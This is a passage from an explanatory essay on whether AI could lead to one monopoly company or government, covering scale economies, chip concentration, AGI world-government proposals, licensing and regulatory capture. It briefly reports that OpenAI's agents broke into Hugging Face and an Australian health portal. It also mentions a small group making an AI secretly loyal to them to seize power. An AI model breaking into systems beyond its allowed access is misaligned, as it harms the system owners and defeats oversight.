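The gap matters commercially only for work that the followers can't yet do. In September 2026, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* estimated that both kinds of model could handle tasks of up to about eight hours, while only closed models could handle tasks of eight to twelve hours, which open-weight models would reach about four months later. Mozilla campaigns for open software, so it has some reason to present the gap as small. Interconnects describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up", because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. A leader that did this could always charge monopoly prices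 for something, even if each monopoly lasted only a few months.

### How large a company can grow

Companies also stop growing because large organisations are hard to run. A company with 10 employees has 45 pairs of people who might need to agree on something, while one with 100 employees has 4,950. Managers have to check whether people are working, departments compete for budgets, and employees often soften bad news before it reaches senior managers. Past a certain size, a company can lose more from these problems than it gains from growing.

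Wei Dai argues in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* that AI could remove most of the management problems that limit a company's size. AGI (artificial general intelligence) roughly means AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. In Dai's example, every worker in a company is an AGI with the same goals as the chief executive. No one has to supervise these workers or offer them bonuses, and they have no reason to hide mistakes. The company could therefore grow far larger than any company today.

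It would also gain by merging with its suppliers. Suppose a chip costs $20 to make, and the number of chips customers buy is 100 minus the price in dollars. If a monopoly manufacturer sells to a monopoly retailer, the manufacturer's most profitable price is $60 and the retailer's is $80. Customers buy 20 chips, and the two companies together make $1,200. If they merge, their most profitable price is $60, customers buy 40 chips, and the merged company makes $1,600. Customers and owners both do better, so it would be hard to object to the merger on price alone. Dai sees no reason, on efficiency grounds, why copies of one AGI shouldn't control everything, and thinks some countries might see this too and put all their productive resources under one AGI.

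We can't tell from this argument which company would grow. If carmakers and supermarkets could rent equally obedient agents, they could all become larger, and the country might end up with a few giants in each industry. An AI company would have a special advantage only if it kept its best agents for itself. Dai's argument also depends on someone solving alignment.

Even perfectly loyal workers can know different things, and economists have argued for a century about whether one organisation could use everything its members know. In 1920, Ludwig von Mises argued that a socialist economy could not allocate resources efficiently, because without private ownership there would be no market prices for things like machines and factories. In the 1930s, Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied that a planning board could set prices and production targets itself if it had enough information.

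Friedrich Hayek answered in 1945 that the board could never have enough information. Much of the knowledge that matters in an economy is local, short-lived or hard to put into words. A haulier may know of a lorry that will be half empty tomorrow, and a shopkeeper may know which customer will come back for peppermint ice cream. Even if everyone could report all this, no single mind could process it. Hayek concluded that the people on the spot should make the decisions.

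In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, a chapter for a National Bureau of Economic Research volume, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI weakens both points. Sales records, sensors and transcripts can capture knowledge that used to stay in people's heads, and AI can process far more of it than a human manager can. In their economic model, a head office and its local managers can divide ownership in different ways. If only a café's manager can know what the neighbourhood likes, the manager should own the café, because an owner has more reason to keep learning. If the knowledge can move to head office, central ownership may be better.

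In the model, λ is how many times more a manager's extra effort is worth when head office coordinates the café with others. The letter α stands for the fraction of that effort's value that the manager could achieve without head office. With N similar cafés, of which head office can process information about only K, central ownership is certain to produce more value if

λ > (N ÷ K) × [1 + α × (N + 1) ÷ (N − 1)]

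If there are 100 cafés, α is 0.2 and head office can keep track of only 10 cafés, coordination has to make effort about 12 times more valuable before the formula guarantees that central ownership is better. If AI lets head office keep track of all 100, coordination has to make effort only 1.2 times more valuable. Central ownership could be better at lower values too, because the formula gives a sufficient but not a necessary condition.

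Retail moved in this direction well before modern AI. In the 1980s, the computer system at Mrs. Fields Cookies set when each shop would mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. Walmart began linking its stores by satellite in 1987, and its head office decided what each store would stock. According to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, the four largest American retailers' share of the market has risen from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40% today. Computers probably explain only part of that rise, and four retailers sharing 40% of the market are still far from a monopoly.

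Several of Hayek's points still hold, at least for now. AI still has trouble with rare situations and unusual tastes because it has few examples of them to learn from, although Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect this weakness to shrink. Signals also take time to travel, so a drone or trading program may have to act before head office can reply. And no contract can cover every situation, so whoever is on the spot sometimes needs the authority to decide. These last two points are good reasons to let local machines make decisions, but one company could still own all the machines.

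Two other obstacles would do more to keep companies separate. First, a manufacturer would have good reason to withhold its production records from an AI company, even if they could be copied. Second, nobody knows in advance which ideas will work. Goldstein and Salib argue that even leading experts are bad at predicting how AI will develop, so the only way to find out is for many companies to invest heavily in different ideas. A single company could run rival experiments internally, but it would have less reason to fund one that threatened its main product. Laws might also keep companies apart even where merging would be more efficient.

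### A monopoly in chips

The nearest thing to a monopoly in AI today is in the equipment that developers depend on. Akimitsu measured several stages of the supply chain on the same index:

| Stage | Largest share | Index |
|---|---|---|
| AI models, by usage | 19% | about 1,150 |
| Cloud computing | 63% for the top three firms | 1,410 |
| High-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the AI chip | about 57% | 4,174 |
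| Advanced packaging, which joins chip and memory | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 100% (the Dutch company ASML) | about 10,000 |

One firm also supplies about 86% of AI chips, and that share alone would put the index above 7,000.

A company could monopolize chips without monopolizing AI models. ASML sells machines to chip manufacturers and has no AI model that competes with OpenAI's. A dominant chip designer can take much of the profit from AI by charging developers high prices, but it benefits from having several developers bid for its chips. If only one were left, that developer could bargain much harder. High prices also encourage customers to find alternatives. Google already designs its own AI chips, and Amazon and Microsoft were working on theirs in 2024.

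A supplier can do more harm by withholding a product than by raising its price. Suppose AI chips make up half the cost of running an agent, and the metal gallium makes up a thousandth. Doubling the price of chips would raise that cost by 50%, while doubling the price of gallium would raise it by 0.1%. But a developer that couldn't get chips would have no agents to sell, and a chip manufacturer with no gallium might have to stop production.

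A bottleneck in chips could lead to a monopoly in models if a supplier sold to only one developer, or if a rich developer bought most of the chips before anyone else could. A company that held 80% of the chips could supply roughly 80% of the AI labour, even if its models were no better than its competitors'. To get that many chips, it would have to outbid some of the richest companies in the world, unless a government decided who could buy.

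Governments already have a strong position here because the companies that make AI models are concentrated in very few countries. Akimitsu also calculated the index by developers' nationality instead of by company, and that version rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to about 5,539 in the first seven months of 2026. Almost all of that concentration comes from the United States and China.

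## What a single government could mean

Premise 3 requires one government that has authority over the dominant AI company and is more powerful than every other government, but neither the American nor the Chinese government can overrule the other. Writers on the subject mean different things by a single government. One country's economy could grow so large that other governments could no longer resist it. An alliance, or whichever organisation first builds AGI, could come to govern the world. Or a government could merge all of its own country's AI development into one project, though this would not by itself make it more powerful than its rivals abroad.

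### One country outgrowing the rest

Two countries that grow at the same steady rate keep the same relative size. If both grow by 3% a year and one is a year ahead on the same path, the leader is 3% larger now and will still be 3% larger in a hundred years.

This changes if growth keeps speeding up. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, give a toy example in which an economy's output at time t is

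E(t) = e^(t^n)

Here e is about 2.718. If n is 1, growth is steady. If n is 2, the growth rate itself keeps rising, and an economy that is one unit of time ahead of another is larger by a factor of

e^((t + 1)²) ÷ e^(t²) = e^(2t + 1)

| Time | Follower's output | Leader's output | Leader compared with follower | Leader's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 times | 73% |
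| 1 | 2.7 | 54.6 | 20 times | 95% |
| 2 | 54.6 | 8,103 | about 150 times | 99.3% |

The follower is always exactly one unit of time behind, but its size relative to the leader's shrinks because the leader grows by a larger factor in each unit than in the one before.

The result depends heavily on how long a unit is. If a unit is a year, the follower's economy grows twentyfold in the second year. If it is a decade, a one-year lead is a tenth of a unit, and after twenty years the leader is 1.5 times larger. A short lead is therefore decisive only if growth is explosive, and most economists don't expect that. In a growth model from RAND, an American think tank, AI agents could add about 3.8 percentage points to annual growth. If the United States got that extra growth for twenty years and no other country got any, its share of world output would rise from about 25% to about 41%.

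Even with explosive growth, the example leaves out trade, copying and war. Tom Davidson's speculative essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) adds trade and copying. He wrote it for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI.

Countries that trade with one another grow together, so the followers could form a bloc. If the leader had 25% of world output and the bloc had 75%, the bloc would outgrow the leader. Davidson concludes that a country needs more than half of world output before it can leave everyone else behind. That is a lot, but Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. The United States now produces about a third as much as all other countries put together, and multiplying that ratio by eight would give it roughly 73% of the total. (Davidson's own figure is about 70%.)

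The United States and its allies already have more than half of the world economy, but an alliance has many governments. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them cut off and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson sees this as a reason for allies to hold back, and thinks a common ideology or binding commitments might reassure them. If those failed, repeated splits could turn a dominant alliance into a single dominant country.

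A leading country that stopped trading would lose supplies it can't easily replace, such as ASML's chip-printing machines. Suppose this cut output to a third on all sides. If the leading country's economy then doubled every year, it would regain its original size in about 19 months, and its government might think dominance was well worth the delay.

Copying is a more serious obstacle, because followers can buy the leader's products and take them apart instead of inventing the technology themselves. To prevent this, the leader's government would have to block its own companies from making very profitable sales, since most of the world's workers and factories are in other countries. For example, an American AI might direct the staff of a German factory to build advanced robots, and the robots would then be in Germany. Davidson thinks a country could outgrow the world only with a large, coordinated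 effort to block copying. An alliance might do this against authoritarian countries, or a small group might do it after seizing power. Current American policy partly favors selling technology abroad, since the White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) describes a plan for dominance "through technology exports".

A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* replied that copying would be too slow to matter. If progress ran at 100 times its normal speed, a competitor who took six months to copy a product would be the equivalent of 50 years behind. Davidson answered that followers would have AI to help them copy, but granted that AI six months out of date might not be good enough. Raschka estimates that the best Chinese open-weight model is about three months behind, and by that estimate nobody clearly has a six-month lead at present.

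Other governments might also resist. In a comment on the same essay, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace points out that the American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States can dominate neither, because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson conceded the oversight but thought that a large enough technological lead might eventually let a country destroy its enemy's weapons before they could be launched. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) takes a similar view. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Winter-Levy and the former White House official Nikita Lalwani call such a strike a gamble even for a country that could destroy 95% of an enemy's arsenal, which would leave 20 of 400 warheads.

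Rivals might also act before they had been outgrown. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) describes the fear that other countries could be tempted to launch a preventive strike on a country close to superintelligence. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed a standoff called "mutually assured AI malfunction", in which each power holds back because it expects the others to sabotage any attempt at dominance.

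A leader that overcame these obstacles could still lose its position once growth stopped, just as a company could lose a lead in research. If growth in the example stopped when output reached 8,103, the follower would catch up one unit of time later. To make its lead last, the leader might secure patents, minerals and sites for power stations, as MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest. Davidson suggests taking resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. But it isn't clear that a country with 60% of world output could take much more than 60% of those resources.

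Davidson also asks whether one company could outgrow the world, which would give enormous power to any government that controlled it. The world has about $400 trillion of physical capital. A company that started with $1 trillion of robots and factories, and doubled them every month, would have $512 trillion after nine months. If doubling took a year, it would have only $1.7 trillion by then. Davidson originally expected doubling times of about a year just after AGI. He now finds faster growth more plausible, but still thinks the company probably wouldn't outgrow the world.

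### A project that becomes a world government

A government whose researchers built AGI first might also become more powerful than the others long before its economy outgrew theirs. According to Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), the first project to build AGI could turn into a world government without anyone planning it. The project's board would decide whose instructions the AGI followed. If a large intelligence explosion followed, the board would control systems far more capable than anyone else's. The board could perhaps automate almost the whole economy, raise a robot army, disarm other powers and stop them from building superintelligence. Everyone else would then have only as much power as the project chose to give back.

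For an intelligence explosion to concentrate power in one project, it would have to be fast, last a long time and take place mostly inside that project. Forethought thinks an intelligence explosion is fairly likely but says nobody knows whether it would have these features. It considers a private company the least likely to gain such power, because the company's government has an army and could step in. A national project would have no such authority above it, though other countries could threaten war or withhold chipmaking parts until it shared its models.

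Forethought tentatively concludes that, if world government is a real possibility, a group of democracies should run the project under a temporary agreement. If one of them became authoritarian, the others could resist. Forethought prefers this to a project run by every country, partly because 64% of people in a 24-country survey thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to take part in the democracies' project.

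Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* turns the idea into a draft treaty, modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that countries set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and four countries important to chipmaking: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would need the project's permission to train any model with more than 10^27 operations. The arrangements would be temporary, with permanent ones due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

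The United States would hold 52% of the project and the other eight founders 15% between them. Countries in good standing would get 10%, and later members could buy the remaining 23%. Votes would be proportional to these shares, so the United States could make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as which company builds the AGI and when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The nine founders together would have 67% of the votes, just enough for a two-thirds majority. Each founder would also have access to switches that could shut down the data centres, and would keep one part of the encrypted model.

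On paper, then, the project would act like one government day to day and like an alliance when the stakes were highest. Whether it stayed that way would depend on how much the United States still needed its partners. The Netherlands has leverage as long as only ASML can make the most advanced chipmaking machines, but it would lose that leverage if American AI learned to build them. The switches might matter more, if they still worked.

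The proposal's author is not confident in it, mainly because nobody has governed anything this way before, the project might be slow and make poor decisions, and it would concentrate power more than well-regulated companies would. The author adds in a footnote that these doubts have grown, because the intelligence explosion might be fairly muted and companies might solve alignment for ordinary commercial reasons. Forethought published both pieces as unfinished work from a line of research that their author doesn't plan to pursue. A muted explosion would reduce the need for a joint project, but it would also make any project much less likely to become a world government.

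### One project at home

A government could centralise AI without intending to rule other countries. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Davidson and Rose Hadshar, compares a single project with several, where "Western" mostly means American. The government could merge the existing developers or shut down all but the leading one. Davidson and Hadshar count development as centralised only if one project does all the main training of advanced models, so several companies under strict rules would not count.

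Competition gives companies a reason to hurry and neglect safety. A single project would face less of this pressure, though its teams might race one another. Regulation could also slow down several competing companies. But competition can also encourage safety, because companies look for faults in one another's models and may want to seem safer than their competitors.

The race with China could become more or less intense. If the United States pooled its chips and gained a longer lead, it could slow down at the most dangerous stage without falling behind. But China might respond by speeding up, and politicians who had justified the project as a way to beat China would find it hard to pause.

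It isn't clear that one project would be faster. If four equal developers pooled their chips and efficiency grew sixfold a year, having four times as many chips would be equivalent to about nine months of research. The project would get this gain only once, so if bureaucracy then halved the speed of its research, it would lose the whole advantage after 18 months. Xavier O'Rourke, commenting on *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, argues that progress depends on thousands of small decisions about hiring, data and failed experiments, and that one project would probably make them less well than the best of several companies. Another commenter blamed centralised funding for decades of slow progress in nuclear fusion, because most of the money went to one type of reactor. Others replied that the materials and computers weren't good enough until recently. A slower project might be a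 good thing if researchers used the time to make AI safe.

A single project would have fewer systems to protect and more help from the government, but spies would try harder to get in. It might also employ more people. In one of the authors' examples, three companies with 100 employees each give way to a national project with 1,000, any of whom could leak something. A commenter countered that several projects are only as secure as the weakest. If thieves had a 50% chance of robbing one large project, but a 33% chance at each of three smaller ones, their chance of at least one success would be

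1 − 0.67³ ≈ 70%

The commenter made these numbers up, and the calculation treats the three attempts as independent. One author replied that what matters is whether security is good enough, and expected that the American government could protect two to five projects to a high standard.

The concentration of power worries Davidson and Hadshar most. With no Western competitor, fewer outsiders would have the expertise to notice wrongdoing, and the project would have less reason to sell its best models to anyone. It would also grow closer to the government, since the president's limited attention would not be split among several projects. A small group might secretly make the AI loyal to them and use it to seize power. Rules could reduce these dangers, for example by banning the project from political lobbying or by letting other companies adapt and sell its models. But a monopoly could abandon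 those rules once nobody was strong enough to enforce them, whereas a company with competitors has to keep serving its customers to survive. Good intentions might not last either. People behave well partly because they depend on others of similar power, and the project's leaders would depend on hardly anyone.

Davidson and Hadshar's best guess is that centralising would be bad on balance, because of the risk from concentrated power. They are very unsure about this, but they argue more firmly that nobody should be confident it would be good. They expect how well a government designs either system to matter more than the number of projects. They also deny that a single project is inevitable, because AGI might earn enough to support more than one, and a government could work closely with several companies without merging them.

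Their verdict rests partly on their view that the chance of disaster from misaligned AI is below 10%. A more worried commenter compared building AGI to drawing balls from an urn in which some of the balls are catastrophic. If each project had an independent 5% chance of producing such an AI, the risk with five projects would be about 23%. Davidson replied that one successful project could also rescue the rest, perhaps by finding an alignment method the others could use. The commenter doubted that companies would give away such valuable secrets. A later comment concludes that two projects are probably better than either one or six.

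This seems reasonable, because most of the protection against abuse comes from having a second project. A sixth adds little protection and brings its own chance of an accident.

### Two rival blocs

Suppose the United States merges its AI developers into one project and China does the same. Each country would then have one AI organisation under one government, and new developers could not enter the field. To people living in either country, this might look very much like the arrangement. But neither government would outweigh the other, so premise 3 would be false.

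The world may be closer to a division between two countries than to domination by one. Akimitsu's index of AI models by nationality is now about what it would be if one country had 66% of usage and another had 34%.

A second bloc would most help people outside both. A Brazilian hospital could buy from whichever project offered better terms, and an American project that charged too much would lose foreign customers to the Chinese one. Each government would also have a reason to keep its project competent, because the other would take advantage if the project stagnated. People inside the blocs would gain less if their governments banned foreign AI. They could be worse off, since fear of spies would give each government an excuse to watch its researchers and silence its critics.

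Centralising AI development in the United States could make two blocs more likely. Davidson and Hadshar expect that China would respond to a single American project by developing AGI faster and trying harder to steal American models. If China succeeded, the American government would have complete authority over AI at home but face a stronger rival abroad.

Some commenters asked why the United States and China shouldn't share one global project. The case for this is in one way stronger than the case for merging American companies, because the American government can regulate a race between its own companies, but nobody can regulate a race between the two countries. But one author thought it very unlikely that they would agree to share a project. Even if they did, two governments that could block each other's decisions would not be a single government.

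Two blocs could still become one if growth accelerated as in MacAskill and Moorhouse's example and the follower failed to copy the leader's technology. A bloc that started one unit of time ahead would have 95% of the two blocs' combined output one unit later. The follower would still have its nuclear weapons, and it would have a strong reason to attack the leader's data centres before it fell too far behind.

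## How entry to the market would be restricted

A government could have full authority over the dominant AI company and still let anyone compete with it. Under premise 4, newcomers would need a government licence to enter the market. How much this restricted entry would depend on what the licence covered and who could get one. A government might require a licence to buy chips or only to sell finished products, and it might admit everyone who passes a test or only three firms.

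### What a licence could cover

Suppose a newcomer wants to sell a bookkeeping agent to the bakery in the imaginary country. The newcomer has to get chips, find a data centre to run them in, train a model, release it and win customers. The licensing office could intervene at any of these points.

Chips are the easiest to control because so few companies make them. The United States already requires licences to export some AI chips, and a bill in the U.S. Congress, the *AI OVERWATCH Act*, would write such a requirement into law. To keep out new domestic companies, the government would have to license sales within the country too. Refusing a licence would then shut a company out almost completely, because it cannot train or run a model without chips.

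The newcomer could get round a chip licence by renting computers from a cloud company, so the office might license data centres as well. The U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, is a step towards this. It would have the energy secretary evaluate advanced AI systems and send Congress a plan for overseeing them. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, the plan would have to propose continuous monitoring of hardware and cloud services. Congress Docket lists licensing among the plan's subjects, and nationalisation among the options the evaluators could propose.

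A licensing rule for training needs a threshold, or the thousands of students who train small models every year would need licences too. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill sets it at 10^26 operations. If training becomes six times more efficient each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 1.7 × 10^25 next year and 2.8 × 10^24 the year after, so a fixed threshold would soon let companies build equally capable models without a licence. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a bill that would solve this by letting a new Department of Artificial Intelligence move the threshold as the technology advances, though the department would then also decide who needs its permission.

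*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sponsored by Sanders and Casar, would also pause advanced development until the department had its rules ready. It would ban outright any system that matches or exceeds human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks". On a loose reading, that might already cover today's best models.

A newcomer would have to pay for training before it could get a licence to release its model. If it spends $1 billion and has a 20% chance of refusal, it has to earn $1.25 billion when it succeeds to break even on average. Investors might stay away even if the licensing office rarely refused anyone. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that senators are drafting a bill that would let the government block the release of models it considers unsafe. A company could challenge the decision in federal court.

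A release licence doesn't stop a company from using an unreleased model to speed up its own research. Some proposals would therefore require companies to evaluate a model before using it to build the next one. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) finds this more practical than a general ban on self-improving AI, but asks who would set the criteria and decide whether a model had met them.

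Finally, the office could license particular uses, such as diagnosing patients. This restricts entry least, because a company without that license could still sell its AI for other uses.

A refusal deters companies only if the penalty for ignoring it is severe. Under Hawley and Blumenthal's bill before the U.S. Congress, a developer that deployed a model without complying would pay at least $1 million a day. That minimum fine comes to $365 million a year, about 0.7% of OpenAI's annualised revenue. A large company might treat it as a business expense, but it would bankrupt most newcomers. Sanders and Casar want prison sentences of up to 20 years and, for companies, a "corporate death penalty".

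If newcomers needed the dominant company's permission to enter the market, the company could cut them off without giving a reason, and they might have no court to appeal to.

### A safety rule or a cap on firms

A market that requires licenses can still have many firms, just as most countries license drivers and have millions of them. Under a safety rule, the licensing office considers only the applicant, while under a cap it also considers how many firms there already are. If ten companies apply and all meet the standard, they all get licenses under a safety rule, but only three do under a cap of three.

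Hawley and Blumenthal's bill is closer to a safety rule, because any developer could deploy a model if it took part in the evaluation programme and supplied the required information. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill described in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), is also a safety rule. It would require audits and incident reports, and a developer's duties would depend on its size.

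An expensive safety rule can work like a cap on the number of companies, because small ones can't afford to comply. If compliance costs $200 million a year, that is 0.4% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, but twice the revenue of a company that takes in $100 million. Lighter requirements for small developers would avoid this, though a small developer could also build something dangerous.

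Safety can also be a reason for a real cap on the number of developers, as in the comparison with drawing balls from an urn. But this justifies a low cap only if having less competition doesn't make the remaining developers much more dangerous.

### Safety or capture

The best argument for restricting entry is that a developer can cause far more harm than it could pay for. Suppose a company worth $20 billion expects to make $1 billion from releasing a model that has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can't lose more than the $20 billion it is worth, so its expected loss is only $200 million and releasing the model looks profitable. Lawsuits after the event can't correct this, but a licence can if the office is able to recognise a dangerous model.

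There is already some evidence of the danger. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) recounts how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and the portal of Australia's public health system. A U.S. Congress bill from December 2024 warned of a worse danger, that AI could help people develop biological and chemical weapons. If an open-weight model turned out to have this ability, nobody could withdraw it. Caution also puts companies at a disadvantage to their competitors. OpenAI has said that its pause in training and testing in September 2026 came "at a real competitive cost", as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

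The economist George Stigler gave the classic reason for distrusting such arguments in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit, and that keeping out new competitors is one of the main benefits they seek. One of his examples was the board that had regulated American airlines since 1938 and had not let in a single new major airline. Economists use the term "regulatory capture" for cases where a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates.

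Companies can capture the office without bribing anyone. Suppose a cap lets three AI companies charge 100 million customers an extra dollar a month. Each company gains $400 million a year, enough to pay for many lobbyists and technical experts, while each customer loses only $12 a year, which is hardly worth writing to a senator about. The office will therefore hear mostly from the companies, and it may need them to explain how the models work.

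AI companies have the money and political access to influence regulation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with President Trump, according to the Reuters story *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026). Görgen reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been planning their own standards body, which would define how companies report incidents. OpenAI has also called for mandatory national safety requirements. None of this proves regulatory capture, because people who sincerely feared a catastrophe would also want standards.

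It would be better evidence if the office published its standard and then turned away firms that met it, since safety could hardly be the reason. The resale price of a licence would be another clue. If any firm that meets the standard can get a licence, one should sell for roughly what it costs to meet the standard. New York City capped the number of its taxis, and by 2014 the right to run one was worth about $1 million, far more than it costs to make a taxi safe. Exempting models already on sale from the rules would also be suspicious.

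Five years without a catastrophe would be weak evidence that licensing works. If the chance of a catastrophe without licences were 2% a year, there would still be a 90% chance of five years without one (0.98^5 ≈ 0.90). The licensing office could therefore claim credit for a safety record it had no effect on. Counting smaller incidents would be more useful because they are more common.

### Three earlier cases

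On 31 December 1600, Elizabeth I chartered the English East India Company and gave it a monopoly on English trade east of the Cape of Good Hope, initially for fifteen years. English merchants who traded there without the company's permission could lose their ships and goods, which the Crown and the company would split equally.

In return, the state got customs duties and, later, loans. When a rival group offered the government £2 million in 1698, the group also got a charter, and the two companies competed until they merged about ten years later. The old company had also paid for influence. Parliament found that it had spent nearly £90,000 on gifts to powerful people in 1693, the year it renewed its charter.

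The monopoly lasted more than two centuries, during which the company began to collect taxes in Bengal and built an army of around 200,000. The company nearly went bankrupt in the 1770s, and Parliament rescued it in exchange for more control. Parliament then ended the monopoly in stages, opening the Indian trade to other merchants in 1813 and the China trade twenty years later. The Crown took over the government of India in 1858, after a rebellion.

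AT&T's monopoly on American telephone service was closer to a bargain with regulators. After its main patents expired in the 1890s, it faced thousands of small competitors and bought many of them. In 1913, under threat of an antitrust case, it agreed to connect the remaining competitors to its long-distance lines and to restrict further purchases. From 1934, a federal commission oversaw its interstate prices, and a company that wanted to build a new interstate line had to show that the public needed it. A competent applicant could fail that test, which made it more like a cap on entry than a safety rule.

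AT&T was supposed to provide affordable service to nearly everyone. A 1956 settlement also kept it out of unregulated businesses and made it license its existing patents, mostly for free. Many customers were happy with the service, and AT&T's laboratory invented the transistor. But the company also used the rules against harmless products. In 1955, the Federal Communications Commission sided with AT&T against the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that snapped onto a telephone so other people in the room couldn't hear the call. A court overturned the decision the next year. MCI, a small company, applied in 1963 to build a microwave link between Chicago and St Louis and waited six years for permission.

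The government sued AT&T in 1974, and the company broke up on 1 January 1984. Seven regional companies took over the local monopolies, while AT&T kept the long-distance business and had to compete for it. Its share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90% to about 55% in ten years, so the market could support more than one firm by then, though it is harder to say whether it could have in 1913.

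The United States regulates the safety of nuclear power but doesn't cap the number of companies that can enter the industry. The government kept reactors to itself until 1954, when Congress allowed private companies to apply for licences. Licensed companies had to meet detailed standards and accept inspections. They also benefited from a 1957 law that limited their liability for accidents. At first, a single agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress split it up in 1974, partly because critics thought it was too close to the industry.

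Any company may apply to build a reactor, but few do. NuScale, which designs small reactors, said it had spent over $500 million and two million hours of work preparing one design for approval. American utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered in the late 1970s, though high interest rates and weak demand for electricity also contributed. The licensing system, which is still in force, has probably prevented accidents, but some of the unbuilt reactors would have replaced coal plants, whose air pollution kills people.

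An AI licence could go wrong in any of these ways. The nuclear case may be the most relevant to current proposals, because most of them are safety rules that would not formally limit the number of firms.

### What a monopoly would do to output and wages

If restricted entry left only one AI producer, the country would probably get less AI. In the economic model in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026), a monopolist produces less AI than competing producers would, because limiting the supply keeps the price up.

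Jackson and Kanik's simulations use a simple case with equal numbers of replaceable workers and builders, and no third group. Output is

Y = √(R + X) × √B

where R is the number of replaceable workers, X is the amount of AI and B is the number of builders who are not busy making AI. The table gives the results when AI is four and nine times as productive as it has to be before anyone uses it. Output and wages are 100 before AI arrives.

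| | Four times: competition | Four times: monopoly | Nine times: competition | Nine times: monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 125 | 119 | 167 | 149 |
| Wage of replaceable workers | 50 | 69 | 33 | 54 |
| Wage of builders | 200 | 144 | 300 | 186 |
| Monopoly profit | 0 | 12 | 0 | 29 |
| Cost of restoring replaceable workers' old wage | 25 | 15 | 33 | 23 |

The monopolist supplies less than half as much AI as competing producers would. This slows the transition, so replaceable workers lose less at first and the gap between the two groups is smaller. A government that did nothing else to help those workers might prefer a monopoly for their sake.

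A government that compensated them would not. Early on, a tax on the monopolist's profits can't fund the compensation, since a profit of 12 doesn't cover a cost of 15, so the government would have to tax builders as well. Profits become large enough once AI is about 5.9 times as productive as the minimum. But competition is still better for workers, because there is more to share. At nine times the minimum, builders could pay the whole cost under competition and still earn 233, compared with 186 under monopoly even if the profit tax paid for everything.

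A profit tax below 100% doesn't change how much AI the monopolist makes, because the output that earns the most before tax also earns the most after it. Jackson and Kanik assume that at exactly 100% the company would produce as much as competing firms would, but a company that keeps none of its profit has no particular reason to. If the government knew the competitive price of AI, capping the price at that level would be more reliable.

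The model does not determine whether a monopoly would develop AI faster. Faster development could outweigh the loss of output. The model also assumes that people are still needed to build AI. If machines took over that work too, the builders' high wages, which the government was planning to tax, could disappear.

### One trainer and many sellers

Some people hope to get the safety of a single developer without the monopoly prices. Under one proposal, a single centralised project would train the most capable models, test them for catastrophic risks and do almost nothing else. More than five private companies would then adapt the models, build products and compete for customers. The bakery could choose between several bookkeeping agents, all based on the same model. The project could not lobby politicians or sell to the public.

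Competition among retailers alone would not bring prices down. In the earlier example of a chip that costs $20 to make, a company that both made and sold chips charged $60. If the manufacturer sold to competing retailers instead, they would pass on its price to customers, and its most profitable price would still be $60. The government would have to set the wholesale price. If it set that price at $20, customers would buy 80 chips rather than 40.

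It would also be hard to say where training ends and adapting begins, because much of a model's ability now comes from reinforcement learning after its first round of training. If the private companies could do large-scale reinforcement learning, some might end up with dangerous models that the project had never tested, but if they couldn't, the project would still make most of the important decisions.

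The main weakness of these limits, as with other rules for a single project, is that nobody may be strong enough to enforce them. The 1956 settlement largely kept AT&T out of the computer business for decades, but a project with the most capable AI might have better lawyers and engineers than everyone else in the country combined, which AT&T did not.

### The law in December 2026

No federal law in the United States requires a licence to train or sell an AI model. China comes closer to requiring one, because since 2023 companies have had to register many generative AI services with the government and pass a security assessment before offering them to the public. The regulator had registered 346 services by March 2025, far more than a cap of one or three would allow.

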